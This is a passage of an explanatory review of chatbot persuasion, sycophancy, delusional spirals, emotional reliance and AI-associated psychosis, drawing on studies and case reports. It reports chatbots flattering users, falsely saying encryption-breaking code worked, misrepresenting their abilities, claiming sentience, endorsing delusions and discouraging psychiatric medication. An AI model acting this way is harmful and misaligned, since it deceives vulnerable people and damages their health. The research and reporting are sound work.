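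If both campaigns have equally good chatbots, their effects on average opinion should roughly cancel out. Individual voters may still change their minds in opposite directions, and each campaign may feel it has to keep paying for AI because the other has it. If the same voter talks with both chatbots, the second may have an advantage, since the corrective conversation in the conspiracy experiment more than reversed the effect of the first.

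### Who would gain influence

Hackenburg and colleagues describe two ways in which persuasive AI could concentrate power. The best systems may go to those who can pay for them, such as large companies, rich campaigns and governments, which could use AI to replace the professional persuaders they now employ. Or everyone may have access to the same systems, and the companies that build them could gain influence by deciding which positions their models argue for.

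Cheap persuasion could also help people with little money. A small charity that cannot afford canvassers might be able to afford a chatbot that raises more money than canvassers would. Voters could end up better informed if the chatbot's claims are more accurate than the campaign material they would otherwise have seen. Not every political chatbot tries to persuade people. Macdonald (2026) describes a voting-advice chatbot that its designers deliberately made neutral, for use in places such as Canadian high schools.

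There are also good reasons to doubt that AI will have much effect on elections. People have limited attention and existing opinions, and AI doesn't obviously change either. Hackenburg and colleagues note that digital content tends to vary far more in how many people see it than in how persuasive it is. A mediocre message with a huge audience can therefore persuade more people than an excellent one that hardly anyone reads. Few voters are likely to talk with a campaign's chatbot for as long as the study's participants did unless somebody pays them. Platforms may also make it harder for automated accounts to contact people.

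These limits apply much more to campaigns than to the companies that run popular chatbots, because those companies already have an audience. Suppose 30% of voters regularly use a chatbot with a covert slant, and it has the same effect as in the eight-week field experiment, 0.034 standard deviations. If opinions have a standard deviation of 30 points, users' opinions would move by about one point on average. The average across all voters would then move by about 0.3 points, three times as much as in the example of a campaign that reaches 5% of voters.

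That is still a small change, and the slant would probably not affect every issue equally. But an opposing campaign could hardly cancel out a slant it did not know about.

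## Sycophancy and delusional spirals

Sycophancy pushes a chatbot's users in different directions, depending on what they already think, whereas a political slant pushes them all the same way. The effects of sycophancy may cancel out across a population, so a survey of average opinion could miss them completely, but they can lead individual users far from reality.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

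Sycophancy can get worse quickly when a company gives users' approval more weight in training. This seems to have happened with the GPT-4o update that OpenAI finished releasing on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing three days later. OpenAI gives its account in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals. Some reflect whether a reply is correct or safe, and others whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's replies. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

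An invented example shows how this could happen. A user asks for an opinion on a poor business plan, and training scores each reply out of ten for quality and for user approval. An honest reply gets 8 for quality and 5 for approval, while a flattering one gets 5 and 9. If quality counts for 80% of the total, the honest reply scores higher, at 7.4 to 5.8. If the two count equally, the flattering reply scores higher, at 7.0 to 6.5, and training makes flattering replies more common.

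According to OpenAI, the updated model validated people's doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. The company's standard tests hadn't revealed the problem, and none of them measured sycophancy. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the small group of users who tried it liked it, and OpenAI released the update. The user trial had the same weakness as the new training signal, because both relied on whether people liked the replies. On Sunday 27 April OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

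In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. This explanation is plausible, but it was an early assessment. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, and OpenAI didn't separate the effects of those changes from the effect of the ratings.

### Allan Brooks's three weeks with ChatGPT

A delusional spiral is a long exchange in which a user and a chatbot reinforce each other until the user is confident of something outlandish. Allan Brooks, a 47-year-old recruiter from near Toronto with no history of mental illness, went through one in May 2025. He gave his whole chat history to the New York Times, whose report appears in DT Next as *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here’s how it happens*. Over 21 days and about 300 hours, Brooks wrote 90,000 words and ChatGPT wrote more than a million.

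The conversation began on 6 May, when Brooks asked ChatGPT to explain pi after watching a video with his son. He then remarked that current ways of modelling the world seemed too two-dimensional, and ChatGPT called this "incredibly insightful". Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who reviewed the transcript, thinks this was the turning point, when ChatGPT's answers went from fairly straightforward and accurate to flattering.

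ChatGPT soon described Brooks's vague idea about time and numbers as "revolutionary". Eight hours after the question about pi, Brooks, who hadn't finished high school, asked whether he sounded delusional. ChatGPT told him he was "not even remotely crazy" and listed people without formal degrees who had changed the world, including Leonardo da Vinci.

Over the following days, Brooks and the chatbot developed the idea together. He named it Lawrence, and it told him that his theory could solve problems in fields from logistics to cryptography. When he asked for proof, ChatGPT wrote real programs to break standard encryption. When they made little progress, it falsely told him that they had worked, and Brooks didn't have the expertise to notice. His best friend, who was following by text message, got caught up in the story too.

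If Brooks's supposed breakthrough could break encryption, the world's payments and private messages were in danger, and ChatGPT urged him to warn people. He wrote to security experts and government agencies, but only one person replied. ChatGPT told him the others were silent because his findings were so serious, and that at least one security agency was probably watching him, so being ignored seemed to confirm the story. Brooks was skipping meals, sleeping less and using more cannabis.

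Brooks asked ChatGPT for a reality check more than 50 times, and each time it gave a reassuring answer. Finally he described the discovery to Google's Gemini, which he used for his job, and its reply put the chance that the discovery was real at close to zero. Brooks confronted ChatGPT, and after a long argument it wrote that the discovery wasn't real. A psychiatrist who read hundreds of pages of the chat saw signs of a manic episode, though Brooks's therapist did not think he had been psychotic.

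The journalists had Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4 continue Brooks's conversation with ChatGPT from various points, and both gave encouraging replies much like ChatGPT's. They think Gemini had given Brooks a sensible answer earlier because his first message to it contained the whole fantastic claim, whereas ChatGPT had helped to build the claim piece by piece. ChatGPT's memory of earlier chats may also have made things worse.

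The withdrawn update can't have been responsible, since Brooks asked about pi a week after OpenAI restored the earlier version. Besides flattering Brooks, ChatGPT misled him about what it could do when he tried to report the episode to OpenAI through the chat, according to Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher whose analysis Futurism describes.

### How true facts can mislead a careful person

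Brooks kept checking his ideas, so carelessness alone doesn't explain what happened to him. A short calculation shows how much a chatbot's choice of examples can change the beliefs of even someone who reasons well.

Suppose a man thinks there is a 10% chance that he has made an important discovery, which is odds of 1 to 9. A chatbot gives him six pieces of evidence, all true. One might be that an amateur once solved a similar problem. He judges that each piece is twice as likely to turn up if he is right as if he is wrong, so each one doubles the odds:

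odds after six items = 1/9 × 2⁶ = 64/9

probability = 64 / (64 + 9) ≈ 88%

His confidence rises from 10% to 18%, 31%, 47%, 64%, 78% and finally 88%. The arithmetic is correct, but he has assumed that the chatbot is impartial. Perhaps it had twelve items to choose from, and the six it left out would each have halved the odds. All twelve would have left him at 10%. If he had known that the chatbot would find six supporting items whether or not he was right, they should not have changed his confidence.

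### A model of the whole conversation

Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, extend this idea to a conversation in which the user's opinion affects what the chatbot selects. The conversation concerns a yes-or-no fact, H, such as whether vaccines are safe. In the model the truth is H = 1 (they are safe), and H = 0 is the false belief that they are dangerous. The user's belief before round t is pₜ(H), and her belief at the very start is her prior. Each round has four steps:

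1. The user states an opinion, H*. She picks it at random in proportion to her beliefs, so if she is 70% sure that vaccines are safe, she says so 70% of the time.
2. The chatbot privately draws k pieces of evidence, D₁ to Dₖ. These are like the day's headlines, some reassuring and some alarming.
3. The chatbot replies with a claim, ρ, about one of them. With probability π it is sycophantic, and picks the claim that will most increase her belief in H*. Otherwise it is impartial, and reports one of the items truthfully at random.
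4. The user updates her belief using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities:

pₜ₊₁(H) ∝ p′(ρ | H) × pₜ(H)

Here p′(ρ | H) is how likely she thinks that reply would be if H were true. The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", because the values must be rescaled so that her two probabilities add up to 1. The chatbot supports whichever opinion she holds at the time, rather than steering her toward a particular one.

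In the simulations, the user starts out 50% sure of the falsehood. The chatbot draws two items per round, and each item points towards the truth with probability 3/5. The first version of the user thinks the chatbot is always impartial, so each claim for the falsehood multiplies the falsehood's odds by 1.5 (3/5 ÷ 2/5), and each claim for the truth divides them by 1.5. Chandra and colleagues call it a catastrophic spiral if the user becomes at least 99% sure of the falsehood within 100 rounds. This requires 12 more claims for the falsehood than for the truth, because the odds have to reach 99 to 1 and 1.5¹² is about 130.

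Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations at each of 11 rates of sycophancy. Catastrophic spirals were very rare with an impartial chatbot, but significantly more common even when one reply in ten was sycophantic. When every reply was sycophantic, half of the simulated users became convinced of a falsehood. As a rough guide to the real rate, the researchers cite measurements of 50% to 70% for leading models.

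A chatbot that made claims at random also misled some users, but fewer than a sycophantic one did. Sycophancy misleads more users because a supportive reply makes the user more likely to repeat her opinion, which then brings another supportive reply.

### Truthful chatbots and warned users

Preventing a chatbot from making false claims weakens this loop but doesn't break it. Suppose the user says that vaccines are dangerous. A truthful but sycophantic chatbot needs only one alarming item out of two. Both are reassuring with probability (3/5)², or 36%, so it can supply an alarming one the other 64% of the time. An impartial chatbot would do so 40% of the time. If she says that vaccines are safe, the sycophantic chatbot reports an alarming item only when both are alarming, which happens 16% of the time. For a chatbot that is always sycophantic, and a user who believes the falsehood with probability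 q:

chance that the next item supports the falsehood = 0.64q + 0.16(1 − q)

This exceeds one half when q is above about 0.71. The facts she hears then tend to move her further from the truth, even though they are all true. When q is lower, they tend to bring her back to it.

The other remedy is to warn people. Chandra and colleagues' informed user knows how a sycophantic chatbot chooses its replies but not how often this one is sycophantic. At first she considers every value of π equally likely, and after each reply she updates her beliefs about both π and H. If the chatbot agrees with her suspiciously often, she learns to discount what it tells her. Each remedy reduced the number of catastrophic spirals, but even together they didn't bring it down to the level seen with an impartial chatbot. The table shows how sycophantic a chatbot had to be to cause significantly more spirals than an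 impartial one.

| Chatbot | User who assumes it is impartial | User who knows it may be sycophantic |
|---|---|---|
| Can make false claims | 10% of replies or more | 10% to 50% of replies |
| Makes only true claims | 10% of replies or more | 20% of replies or more |

An informed user quickly notices extreme sycophancy, so the false-claims chatbot became less dangerous to her once at least 60% of its replies were sycophantic. The truthful chatbot was more dangerous to her than the false-claims one. Chandra and colleagues suspect this is because selected facts look more like normal evidence than invented ones do.

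Someone who knows that a chatbot is sycophantic can still be misled by it, because knowing that a source is biased doesn't reveal which of its claims are misleading. A user who ignored all of them would also miss the informative ones. The researchers compare this to a result from economics, in which a prosecutor can raise the conviction rate even if the judge knows exactly how the prosecutor selects evidence.

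The remaining risk for an informed user is small. A person with accurate probabilities is wrong about 1% of the time when she is 99% sure. A user who starts at 50% and correctly understands the chatbot should therefore reach 99% confidence in the falsehood in at most about one conversation in 99, averaged over the levels of sycophancy she considered possible. The much higher rates, up to one half, apply to users who wrongly assume that the chatbot is impartial. Chandra and colleagues argue that even a slight increase in risk can do a lot of harm among a billion users. Real people may also be less wary than the informed user. The researchers cite studies in which some people became more sceptical when they noticed sycophancy, while others accepted or liked it.

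### What the model leaves out

The simulated user's only source of information is the chatbot. Brooks had other sources, and his spiral ended when he consulted one of them. The simulated user also never gets tired, becomes attached to the chatbot or stops seeing her friends. *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap* (2026), a later mathematical model, adds a liking for flattery and describes how a user's opinion can switch between a realistic and a delusional interpretation.

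A starting belief of 50% is also high for an outlandish idea. For a user who started at 10%, claims for the falsehood would need to outnumber claims against it by 17, rather than 12. Chandra and colleagues report that a more sceptical starting point makes spirals rarer but doesn't change the pattern. They chose values that seemed plausible rather than fitting them to data, so the results don't estimate how many real users will spiral.

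The researchers also argue that if an ideal reasoner is vulnerable, ordinary people must be too, but this doesn't quite follow. An ideal reasoner has to go where the evidence seems to lead, but stubbornness would protect a person from believing that he has broken the world's encryption, however good the case sounds. The model is good evidence that sycophancy can produce false certainty even when the user's logic is sound. Transcripts are needed to establish whether this happens in real spirals.

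### The chat logs of 19 users

Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, analysed 391,562 messages from 19 people whose chatbot use had harmed them psychologically, according to the users themselves or their families. Some responded to an online survey between September 2025 and January 2026. Others came through the Human Line Project, which supports people emotionally harmed by AI, and journalists referred a few. The researchers excluded logs with no sign of delusions, so their results describe severe cases but can't show how common they are.

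About half of the logs contained invented scientific theories, and about half contained discussions of whether AI was sentient. One person believed they had found a way to see into the future and decided to tell space agencies. Another was writing a screenplay with the chatbot and fell in love with one of the characters.

The researchers read samples of the logs and drew up 28 codes for things that users or chatbots did, such as "the assistant claims others admire or respect the user". An AI model, Gemini 3 Flash, then processed each message along with the three before it and scored how well each code fitted, from 0 to 10. A score of at least 7 counted as a match for most codes, and at least 9 for the others. To check the labels, three people independently judged each of 560 messages, 20 for every code. The AI's labels matched the majority's judgement 78% of the time, but it applied codes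 too freely, and the majority rejected 116 of its 299 matches.

The next table shows how common some of the codes were. Each percentage is an average of the 19 users' individual rates, so the heaviest users don't dominate it. The last column shows how many of the AI's matches were confirmed by a majority of the human coders.

| What the chatbot did | Share of its messages | Users with at least five such messages | Matches confirmed |
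|---|---|---|---|
| Praised or encouraged the user | 65.0% | 19 | 15 of 18 |
| Described the user or their ideas as hugely significant | 37.5% | 19 | 4 of 13 |
| Claimed abilities it didn't have | 36.7% | 19 | 5 of 14 |
| Endorsed a delusion | 29.4% | 19 | 9 of 12 |
| Claimed or implied that it was sentient | 21.2% | 18 | 13 of 14 |
| Expressed friendship | 10.8% | 18 | 1 of 6 |
| Expressed romantic interest | 9.1% | 14 | 11 of 12 |

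These checks are small, but they suggest that the figures for sentience and romance are fairly reliable, while those for friendship and grand significance could be much too high. The study also had no comparison group of people who hadn't been harmed. Chatbots praise and encourage nearly everyone, so 65% might not be unusual. It would be more surprising if a fifth of the messages in ordinary conversations implied that the chatbot was sentient.

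Romance and claims of sentience tended to occur together. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to express it within the next three messages, and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply sentience. Moore and colleagues also tested whether such messages predicted longer conversations:

log(messages remaining) = b₀ + b₁ × (1 if the code is present, otherwise 0) + b₂ × (fraction of the conversation completed)

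If b₁ were 0.7, for example, a message with the code would be followed by about twice as many messages as one without it at the same relative point, because e⁰·⁷ is about 2. When either the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, more than twice as much conversation followed. Claims of sentience also predicted longer conversations.

This result fits the idea that affection keeps people talking, but there are other explanations. A user who is already absorbed in a conversation may be more likely to bring up love or consciousness. The analysis also didn't compare each user only with themselves, and one person wrote or received 31% of all the messages. If that person liked romance and also had long conversations, romance and conversation length would be linked in the data even if neither affected the other. OpenAI's Andrea Vallone told the New York Times that the company wants people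 to return to ChatGPT regularly, not to use it for hours.

Where the researchers could identify the model, most messages came from GPT-4o and about 12% came from GPT-5. GPT-5 was still sycophantic in these logs, but there were too few messages to compare the two models properly.

### Emotional reliance

Emotional reliance is an attachment to a chatbot that displaces other people or obligations. It doesn't require delusion, and it differs from sycophancy because a chatbot can be affectionate and still disagree with its user. Reliance and sycophancy may be hard to separate in practice, though. Chandra and colleagues cite work by Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher in which training models to be warmer also made them more sycophantic.

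*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest trial on this subject. The researchers asked 2,028 British adults to talk with a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They varied the chatbot's warmth with a steering vector, a pattern of numbers added to or subtracted from the model's internal activity. At one extreme the model joked, claimed to have feelings and tried to build a relationship, and at the other it was cold and formal. They also randomly assigned people to discuss either personal matters or British politics.

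In the first conversation, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth the difference was only four points. Attachment grew over the month, with people becoming sadder when conversations ended. Their sadness averaged six points higher with the warm versions. Those who had used a warm version were also keener to seek AI companionship in future. Moderately warm models had the strongest effects, and the typical model released in 2025 was nearly that warm.

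A company that trains its model on users' reactions to single conversations will therefore overestimate how much users will like a warm chatbot a month later. This supports OpenAI's explanation of its April update, although the trial tested warmth rather than how much the chatbot agreed with users.

Kirk and colleagues also found that 23% of participants wanted the AI more over time while liking it less, a pattern they describe as a sign of dependency. For every 23 people who used a warm version instead of a cold one, about one more showed this pattern. The pattern only describes the direction in which someone's ratings moved over four weeks, and some people's ratings would drift that way by chance, so the 23% is not a rate of addiction.

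The attachment brought no measurable benefit. Warm and cold versions had the same effect on depression, anxiety, general wellbeing, loneliness and social connection. People who discussed personal matters ended up with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. Everyone in this trial used a chatbot, so it can't show how they would have felt without one. The researchers also compared them with people who had only one conversation, but didn't assign people to those two groups at random.

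### Whether chatbots make people lonelier

Two smaller trials did include people who didn't use a chatbot. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes an experiment in which 296 first-year students spent two weeks texting a student they didn't know, chatting with a supportive AI "friend" called Sam, or writing a one-sentence journal entry each day. Only those who texted another student became less lonely, although Sam expressed more empathy than the human partners and improved people's mood more than journaling did. The researchers suggest that people also need the chance to support someone else. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) assigned people either to chat with Replika, a popular companion app, or to play word games. After 21 days, the two groups did not differ significantly in social health or relationships,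 although with 183 participants the study could easily have missed a small effect.

These trials give little reason to think that a few weeks of moderate use makes the average person lonelier. The findings look more worrying when people choose how much to use a chatbot. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) followed 981 people who used a chatbot for four weeks, in groups assigned to text or voice and to personal or impersonal topics. None of these assignments had a significant effect on loneliness, socialising, emotional dependence or problematic use. But people who chose to use the chatbot more did worse on these measures, whichever group they were in.

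That could mean that heavy use is harmful, or that people who are already struggling use chatbots more. Suppose a man's marriage ends, and over the next few months he becomes lonelier and spends his evenings talking to a chatbot. The chatbot might be making him lonelier, comforting him a little, or making no difference. In all three cases, the data would show more chatbot use alongside more loneliness.

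Following people for longer helps a little, because researchers can check which change came first. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* tracked more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for a year. When the researchers measured emotional isolation with a single question, heavier social use of chatbots predicted more isolation later. When they used a broader measure of social connection, people who felt less connected went on to use chatbots more, but chatbot use didn't significantly predict a loss of connection. Both could be true, in which case isolation and chatbot use would reinforce each other. The researchers describe their analysis as exploratory and urge caution.

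Long studies also lose participants. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) links sustained companionship on Character.AI, an app where users talk with invented characters, to lower wellbeing, apparently because users spent less time with other people. The researchers surveyed 1,182 users, but only 439 returned about a year later, and 108 of those had stopped using chatbots. The researchers corrected statistically for those who didn't return, but this may not have fully removed the bias if people who were doing well had lost interest in the survey.

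The randomised trials avoid these problems, but they mostly tested about ten minutes of use a day, while Brooks averaged 14 hours. A more direct test would be to pay a random half of heavy users to stop for a month or two and see whether they became less lonely. Even that would include only people willing to stop, who are probably not the most attached.

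## Psychosis and mania associated with chatbot use

Some people have been admitted to psychiatric hospitals with delusions that grew during long conversations with a chatbot. Psychosis is a loss of touch with reality, mainly through delusions or hallucinations, such as hearing voices when nobody is speaking. It can occur in schizophrenia and bipolar disorder, after drug use, or during a physical illness that affects the brain.

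Mania is a period of unusually high energy and an elated or irritable mood. People with mania tend to sleep very little, talk fast and make reckless plans. In severe cases they also have delusions, often about their own importance. Several of the best-documented chatbot cases look more like manic psychosis than schizophrenia.

### Why psychiatrists avoid "AI-induced"

AI-associated psychosis means psychotic symptoms that arise or worsen alongside heavy chatbot use. The term isn't a formal diagnosis. In *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis*, López González reports that doctors at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) prefer "associated" to "induced" because, according to Karthik Sarma, a psychiatrist there, they don't know how the illness and the chatbot use are connected. Heavy use could be just a symptom, like the frequent showers one of his patients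 takes when becoming manic. Chatbot use could also bring on psychosis in someone who would otherwise have stayed well, as lack of sleep or some drugs can. Or it could make an illness start sooner or become more severe in someone who was going to get ill anyway.

John Torous, a psychiatrist in Boston, and two co-authors consider "AI psychosis" a media label for several different things, according to Harvard University's *What to make of AI psychosis* (2026). They classify cases by the chatbot's role, and Augustin, Pollak and Morrin (2026), in *Characterizing the spiral*, summarise the four roles:

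- catalyst: new symptoms appear in someone who was previously healthy
- amplifier: the chatbot makes existing symptoms worse
- co-author: the chatbot helps to develop a harmful story
- object: the delusion is about the chatbot

People with psychosis have long had delusions about radio, television and satellites, and the commentary *AI psychosis is not a new threat* argues that chatbots probably haven't created a new disorder. It accepts that chatbots differ importantly from earlier media because they answer the user, whereas a man who believes that a newsreader is sending him messages gets no reply when he asks about them.

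### From a warning to case reports

Søren Dinesen Østergaard, a psychiatrist at Aarhus University in Denmark, suggested in 2023 that chatbots might worsen delusions in people prone to psychosis, though he had no cases at that point. According to Augustin and colleagues, he thought the conversations felt realistic enough to draw people in, while the technology was obscure enough to allow paranoid explanations. Chatbot users and their relatives then began writing to him, according to Aarhus University's *Professor sees urgent need for research on AI chatbots*, and he called on clinicians to publish reports of patients whose delusions had emerged or worsened during chatbot use.

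Journalists published many such stories in 2025, when psychiatrists had published almost none. When UCSF doctors wrote up a patient late that year, they knew of only one earlier report in the psychiatric literature, about someone who became psychotic after taking sodium bromide at a chatbot's suggestion. The chemical caused that patient's psychosis, so the case has little to do with delusions that develop in conversation. Keith Sakata, another UCSF psychiatrist, had reported treating 12 patients with psychosis-like symptoms tied to long chatbot use, most of them young adults with underlying vulnerabilities, according to the encyclopaedia article *Chatbot psychosis*.

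### A patient who was already ill

*Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old man who believed that coded messages in online media were guiding him on a mission, and who avoided drinking water in case it dissolved the messages. Doctors diagnosed a first episode of psychosis and prescribed an antipsychotic, paliperidone. After six weeks he had improved only slightly. By then he was spending most evenings with a chatbot he called Noah and described as "the only person that understands me".

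When the patient worried about his medicine, the chatbot, Noah, agreed that all chemicals are poisons and encouraged him to skip doses. His doctors switched him to a monthly injection, which meant he had no daily doses to skip. They also helped him delete his chat history, limit his use of the chatbot and join an in-person support group. His delusions weakened over about three months.

His illness was not AI-induced, because he was psychotic before the heavy use began. It can be described as associated with chatbot use, since the chatbot plausibly made his treatment less effective. It is less clear how much giving up Noah helped, because his recovery closely followed the injections.

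### The woman who looked for her brother

*You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) describes the UCSF patient, "Ms A", as a 26-year-old medical professional who had never been psychotic or manic. She took venlafaxine, an antidepressant, and methylphenidate, a stimulant, for depression, anxiety and attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). She had worked with language models and understood how they operate, but had never used a chatbot.

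She began using GPT-4o after a stretch on call left her 36 hours short of sleep. Her brother, a software engineer, had died three years earlier, and she wondered if he had left behind an AI version of himself for her to find. During another sleepless night, she gave the chatbot more and more details about him and told it to use "magical realism energy" to unlock information. ChatGPT warned that it could never replace him and that a full download of his consciousness was impossible. But it also listed traces he had left online and said "digital resurrection tools" were emerging. As she became convinced that she could reach him, it told her, "You're not crazy. You're not stuck. You're at the edge of something."

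A few hours later she was in a psychiatric hospital, agitated, talking fast and convinced that ChatGPT was testing her. Doctors stopped the stimulant, reduced the antidepressant and tried three antipsychotics. Her delusions disappeared on the third, cariprazine. She went home after seven days with a diagnosis of unspecified psychosis and possible bipolar disorder.

Her regular psychiatrist then stopped the cariprazine and restarted both earlier drugs. She went back to ChatGPT, named it Alfred after Batman's butler, and used it for a kind of therapy. It now ran on GPT-5, which she found "much harder to manipulate". Three months after the first episode, she lost sleep again, this time because of air travel. She again believed she was in contact with her brother, and she also thought ChatGPT was taking over her phone. She recovered after three days in hospital and another course of cariprazine.

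Pierre and colleagues call this new-onset psychosis because she had no earlier episode, but they list other things that could have contributed. She had a mood disorder, took a stimulant, had barely slept and described herself as prone to magical thinking. They think the final diagnosis is either a brief psychotic disorder or manic psychosis fuelled by lack of sleep.

The evidence that ChatGPT contributed is stronger for the first episode than for the second. Her doctors concluded from chat logs preceding the first episode that ChatGPT had helped to form the delusion, rather than just featuring in it, as a television might. The second episode developed largely without ChatGPT's encouragement. By then she had stopped an antipsychotic, restarted a stimulant and an antidepressant, missed sleep and resumed heavy chatbot use, and it's impossible to separate the effects of these changes in a single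 case. She might well have become ill again without ChatGPT.

### Patients with no known history

*Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his thirties who came to a London emergency department after about a week of strange behaviour. He had no psychiatric history and no known family history of psychiatric illness. He had slept roughly five hours in six nights and believed that his brain had been rewired and perfected. Just before the strange behaviour began, he had taken a large dose of magic mushrooms, along with ketamine, cocaine and alcohol.

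He talked at length with ChatGPT throughout the week and later gave his doctors a transcript. The chatbot gave some sensible advice, such as to get enough sleep and not to leave his job without a plan, but mostly it encouraged him. When he asked if he had completed life, it told him he had finished "Level 1 of Enlightenment". When he asked what mania was, it told him that he was "expanding" and that people with mania usually lose insight, whereas he was checking in and asking for care. It also discouraged him from taking olanzapine, the antipsychotic his doctors had prescribed, and he refused it at first.

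Doctors detained him under mental health law, and his care plan included the words "no ChatGPT". He eventually recovered and stayed off psychedelic drugs. He called the episode a "drug, music, AI, spiritual psychosis". Shah and Morrin diagnosed a substance-induced manic episode and think the drugs were the more likely cause.

The case of a Danish student comes closer to having no obvious cause except the chatbot. He was in his twenties, used no illegal drugs and had no personal or family history of mental illness. In 2025 he gave ChatGPT about 200 pages of his diary to analyse, and over the next few weeks he came to believe that he belonged to a secret movement that could protect Europe from American tariffs. He became manic and spent several days in hospital, but was well and working full time seven months later. He and his psychiatrists believe the chatbot contributed to his illness. However,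 he was under considerable strain from his thesis and serious illness in his family, and a first manic episode at that age isn't unusual.

Chatbot use can also distract from a physical illness. *Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl with delusions of grandeur. Her parents found thousands of messages on her phone, including chatbot replies that suggested she had supernatural powers. She had also had a cold for a week and arrived with a mild fever and confusion that came and went. Those symptoms can be signs of an infection or inflammation of the brain, and her doctors investigated her physical health extensively.

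### The Danish search of patient records

Østergaard and his colleagues Sidse Godske Olsen and Christian Jon Reinecke-Tellefsen then looked for cases in the records of the psychiatric service of the Central Denmark Region, which covers about 1.4 million people. According to *AI and mental health* (Petrova, 2026), the records contained more than ten million notes on nearly 54,000 patients treated between September 2022 and June 2025. The researchers searched the notes by computer for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and twenty misspellings, such as "ChatGBT". They had collected the misspellings by asking ChatGPT how people mistype its name.

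The search found 181 notes about 126 patients. Olsen and Reinecke-Tellefsen each read the notes and discussed any disagreements. They judged that chatbot use might have harmed 38 patients. Delusions worsened in 11 of them. In six, the chatbot seemed to have worsened suicidal thoughts, or the patient had asked it about ways to self-harm. Five had used a chatbot to count calories obsessively, which aggravated an eating disorder. Mania worsened in a few, and others used chatbots compulsively to relieve the intrusive thoughts of obsessive-compulsive disorder.

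Some patients also used chatbots in ways that seemed constructive. According to the notes, 32 had used them to understand their symptoms, for informal talk therapy or for company when lonely, and 20 had used them to organise practical tasks. These counts don't show that benefit is more common than harm. Psychiatrists are more likely to record that a chatbot reinforced a delusion than that it helped with an everyday task, though patients may also be more willing to mention the everyday task.

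The search must have missed many cases, because doctors in the region don't routinely ask about chatbots and the search terms didn't include other products such as Gemini or Replika. Østergaard calls the 38 patients "the tip of the iceberg" in Aarhus University's *New research*. But the search could also have overcounted harm, because some of these patients would have got worse anyway, and someone who asks a chatbot about self-harm may have been suicidal already. The number of worrying notes rose over time, which Østergaard attributes partly to greater awareness among staff. The study shows that psychiatric patients are having these problems, but it can't show how common they are.

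### A larger study from Tennessee

*Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting*, published in *JAMA Psychiatry* in October 2026, describes a larger search by researchers at Vanderbilt University Medical Center. They searched patients' records for words such as "ChatGPT" and "AI", kept only patients with a diagnosis involving psychosis, and had three people read the notes. That left 73 patients. The raters linked the psychosis to chatbot use in 28 of them. Another 17 used chatbots without apparent harm, and 28 had delusions about AI but no record of using it.

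| | Central Denmark | Vanderbilt |
|---|---|---|
| Patients in the records | nearly 54,000 | 215,712 |
| Period | September 2022 to June 2025 | December 2022 to April 2026 |
| Patients with delusions or psychosis linked to a chatbot | 11 | 28 |
| Per 10,000 patients | about 2.0 | 1.3 |

The rates look similar, but both studies depend on what doctors happened to write down. Both also calculate the rate among all psychiatric patients, most of whom have conditions such as depression and were unlikely to become psychotic. The rate among patients with psychosis would be considerably higher.

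Vanderbilt's raters classified the chatbot's part in each of the 28 cases using four roles that Torous and his co-authors proposed. *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (Psychiatric News, 2026) reports that they classed the chatbot as an amplifier of existing symptoms in 18 cases and as the object of the delusion in about a fifth. They classed it as a catalyst in only three, according to *'AI 정신병'이란 무엇인가* (Lee, 2026), a Korean summary of the study. The rating system has no clinical validation, and it is hard to tell from notes whether a symptom existed before anyone recorded it. Even so, the small number of catalysts suggests that chatbots rarely make healthy people psychotic, at least among those who reach this hospital.

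More surprisingly, 61% of the 28 patients were having their first episode of psychosis, compared with 18% of those who used chatbots without apparent harm. Chatbots may have played no part in starting these episodes, since psychosis usually develops gradually before anyone diagnoses it. Julia Sheffield, one of the researchers, thinks people at this stage are vulnerable because they are "hungry for answers" about the strange things they are starting to experience. They may ask a chatbot to explain a delusion that someone who has had psychosis for ten years might recognise from earlier episodes.

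Other explanations are possible. Doctors probably ask new patients more questions about the previous few months. Schizophrenia and related disorders also tend to begin in the late teens and twenties. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* notes that this age group uses generative AI the most, so some first episodes will coincide with heavy use by chance. The comparison with unharmed chatbot users makes age a less convincing explanation, but that group included only 17 people.

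Twenty-four of the 28 cases date from after the release of GPT-4o in May 2024, and the researchers link this to that model's sycophancy. The timing is weak evidence for that link, because more than half of the study period came after the release, many more people were using chatbots by then, and doctors had begun to read about AI psychosis in the news.

### Grandiose, romantic and paranoid delusions

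Hamilton Morrin, a psychiatrist at King's College London, and his colleagues published a review of these delusions in *The Lancet Psychiatry* in March 2026. According to the technology site DIGIT, they analysed 20 cases from news reports and sorted the delusions into grandiose, romantic and paranoid themes. Grandiose delusions were the most common.

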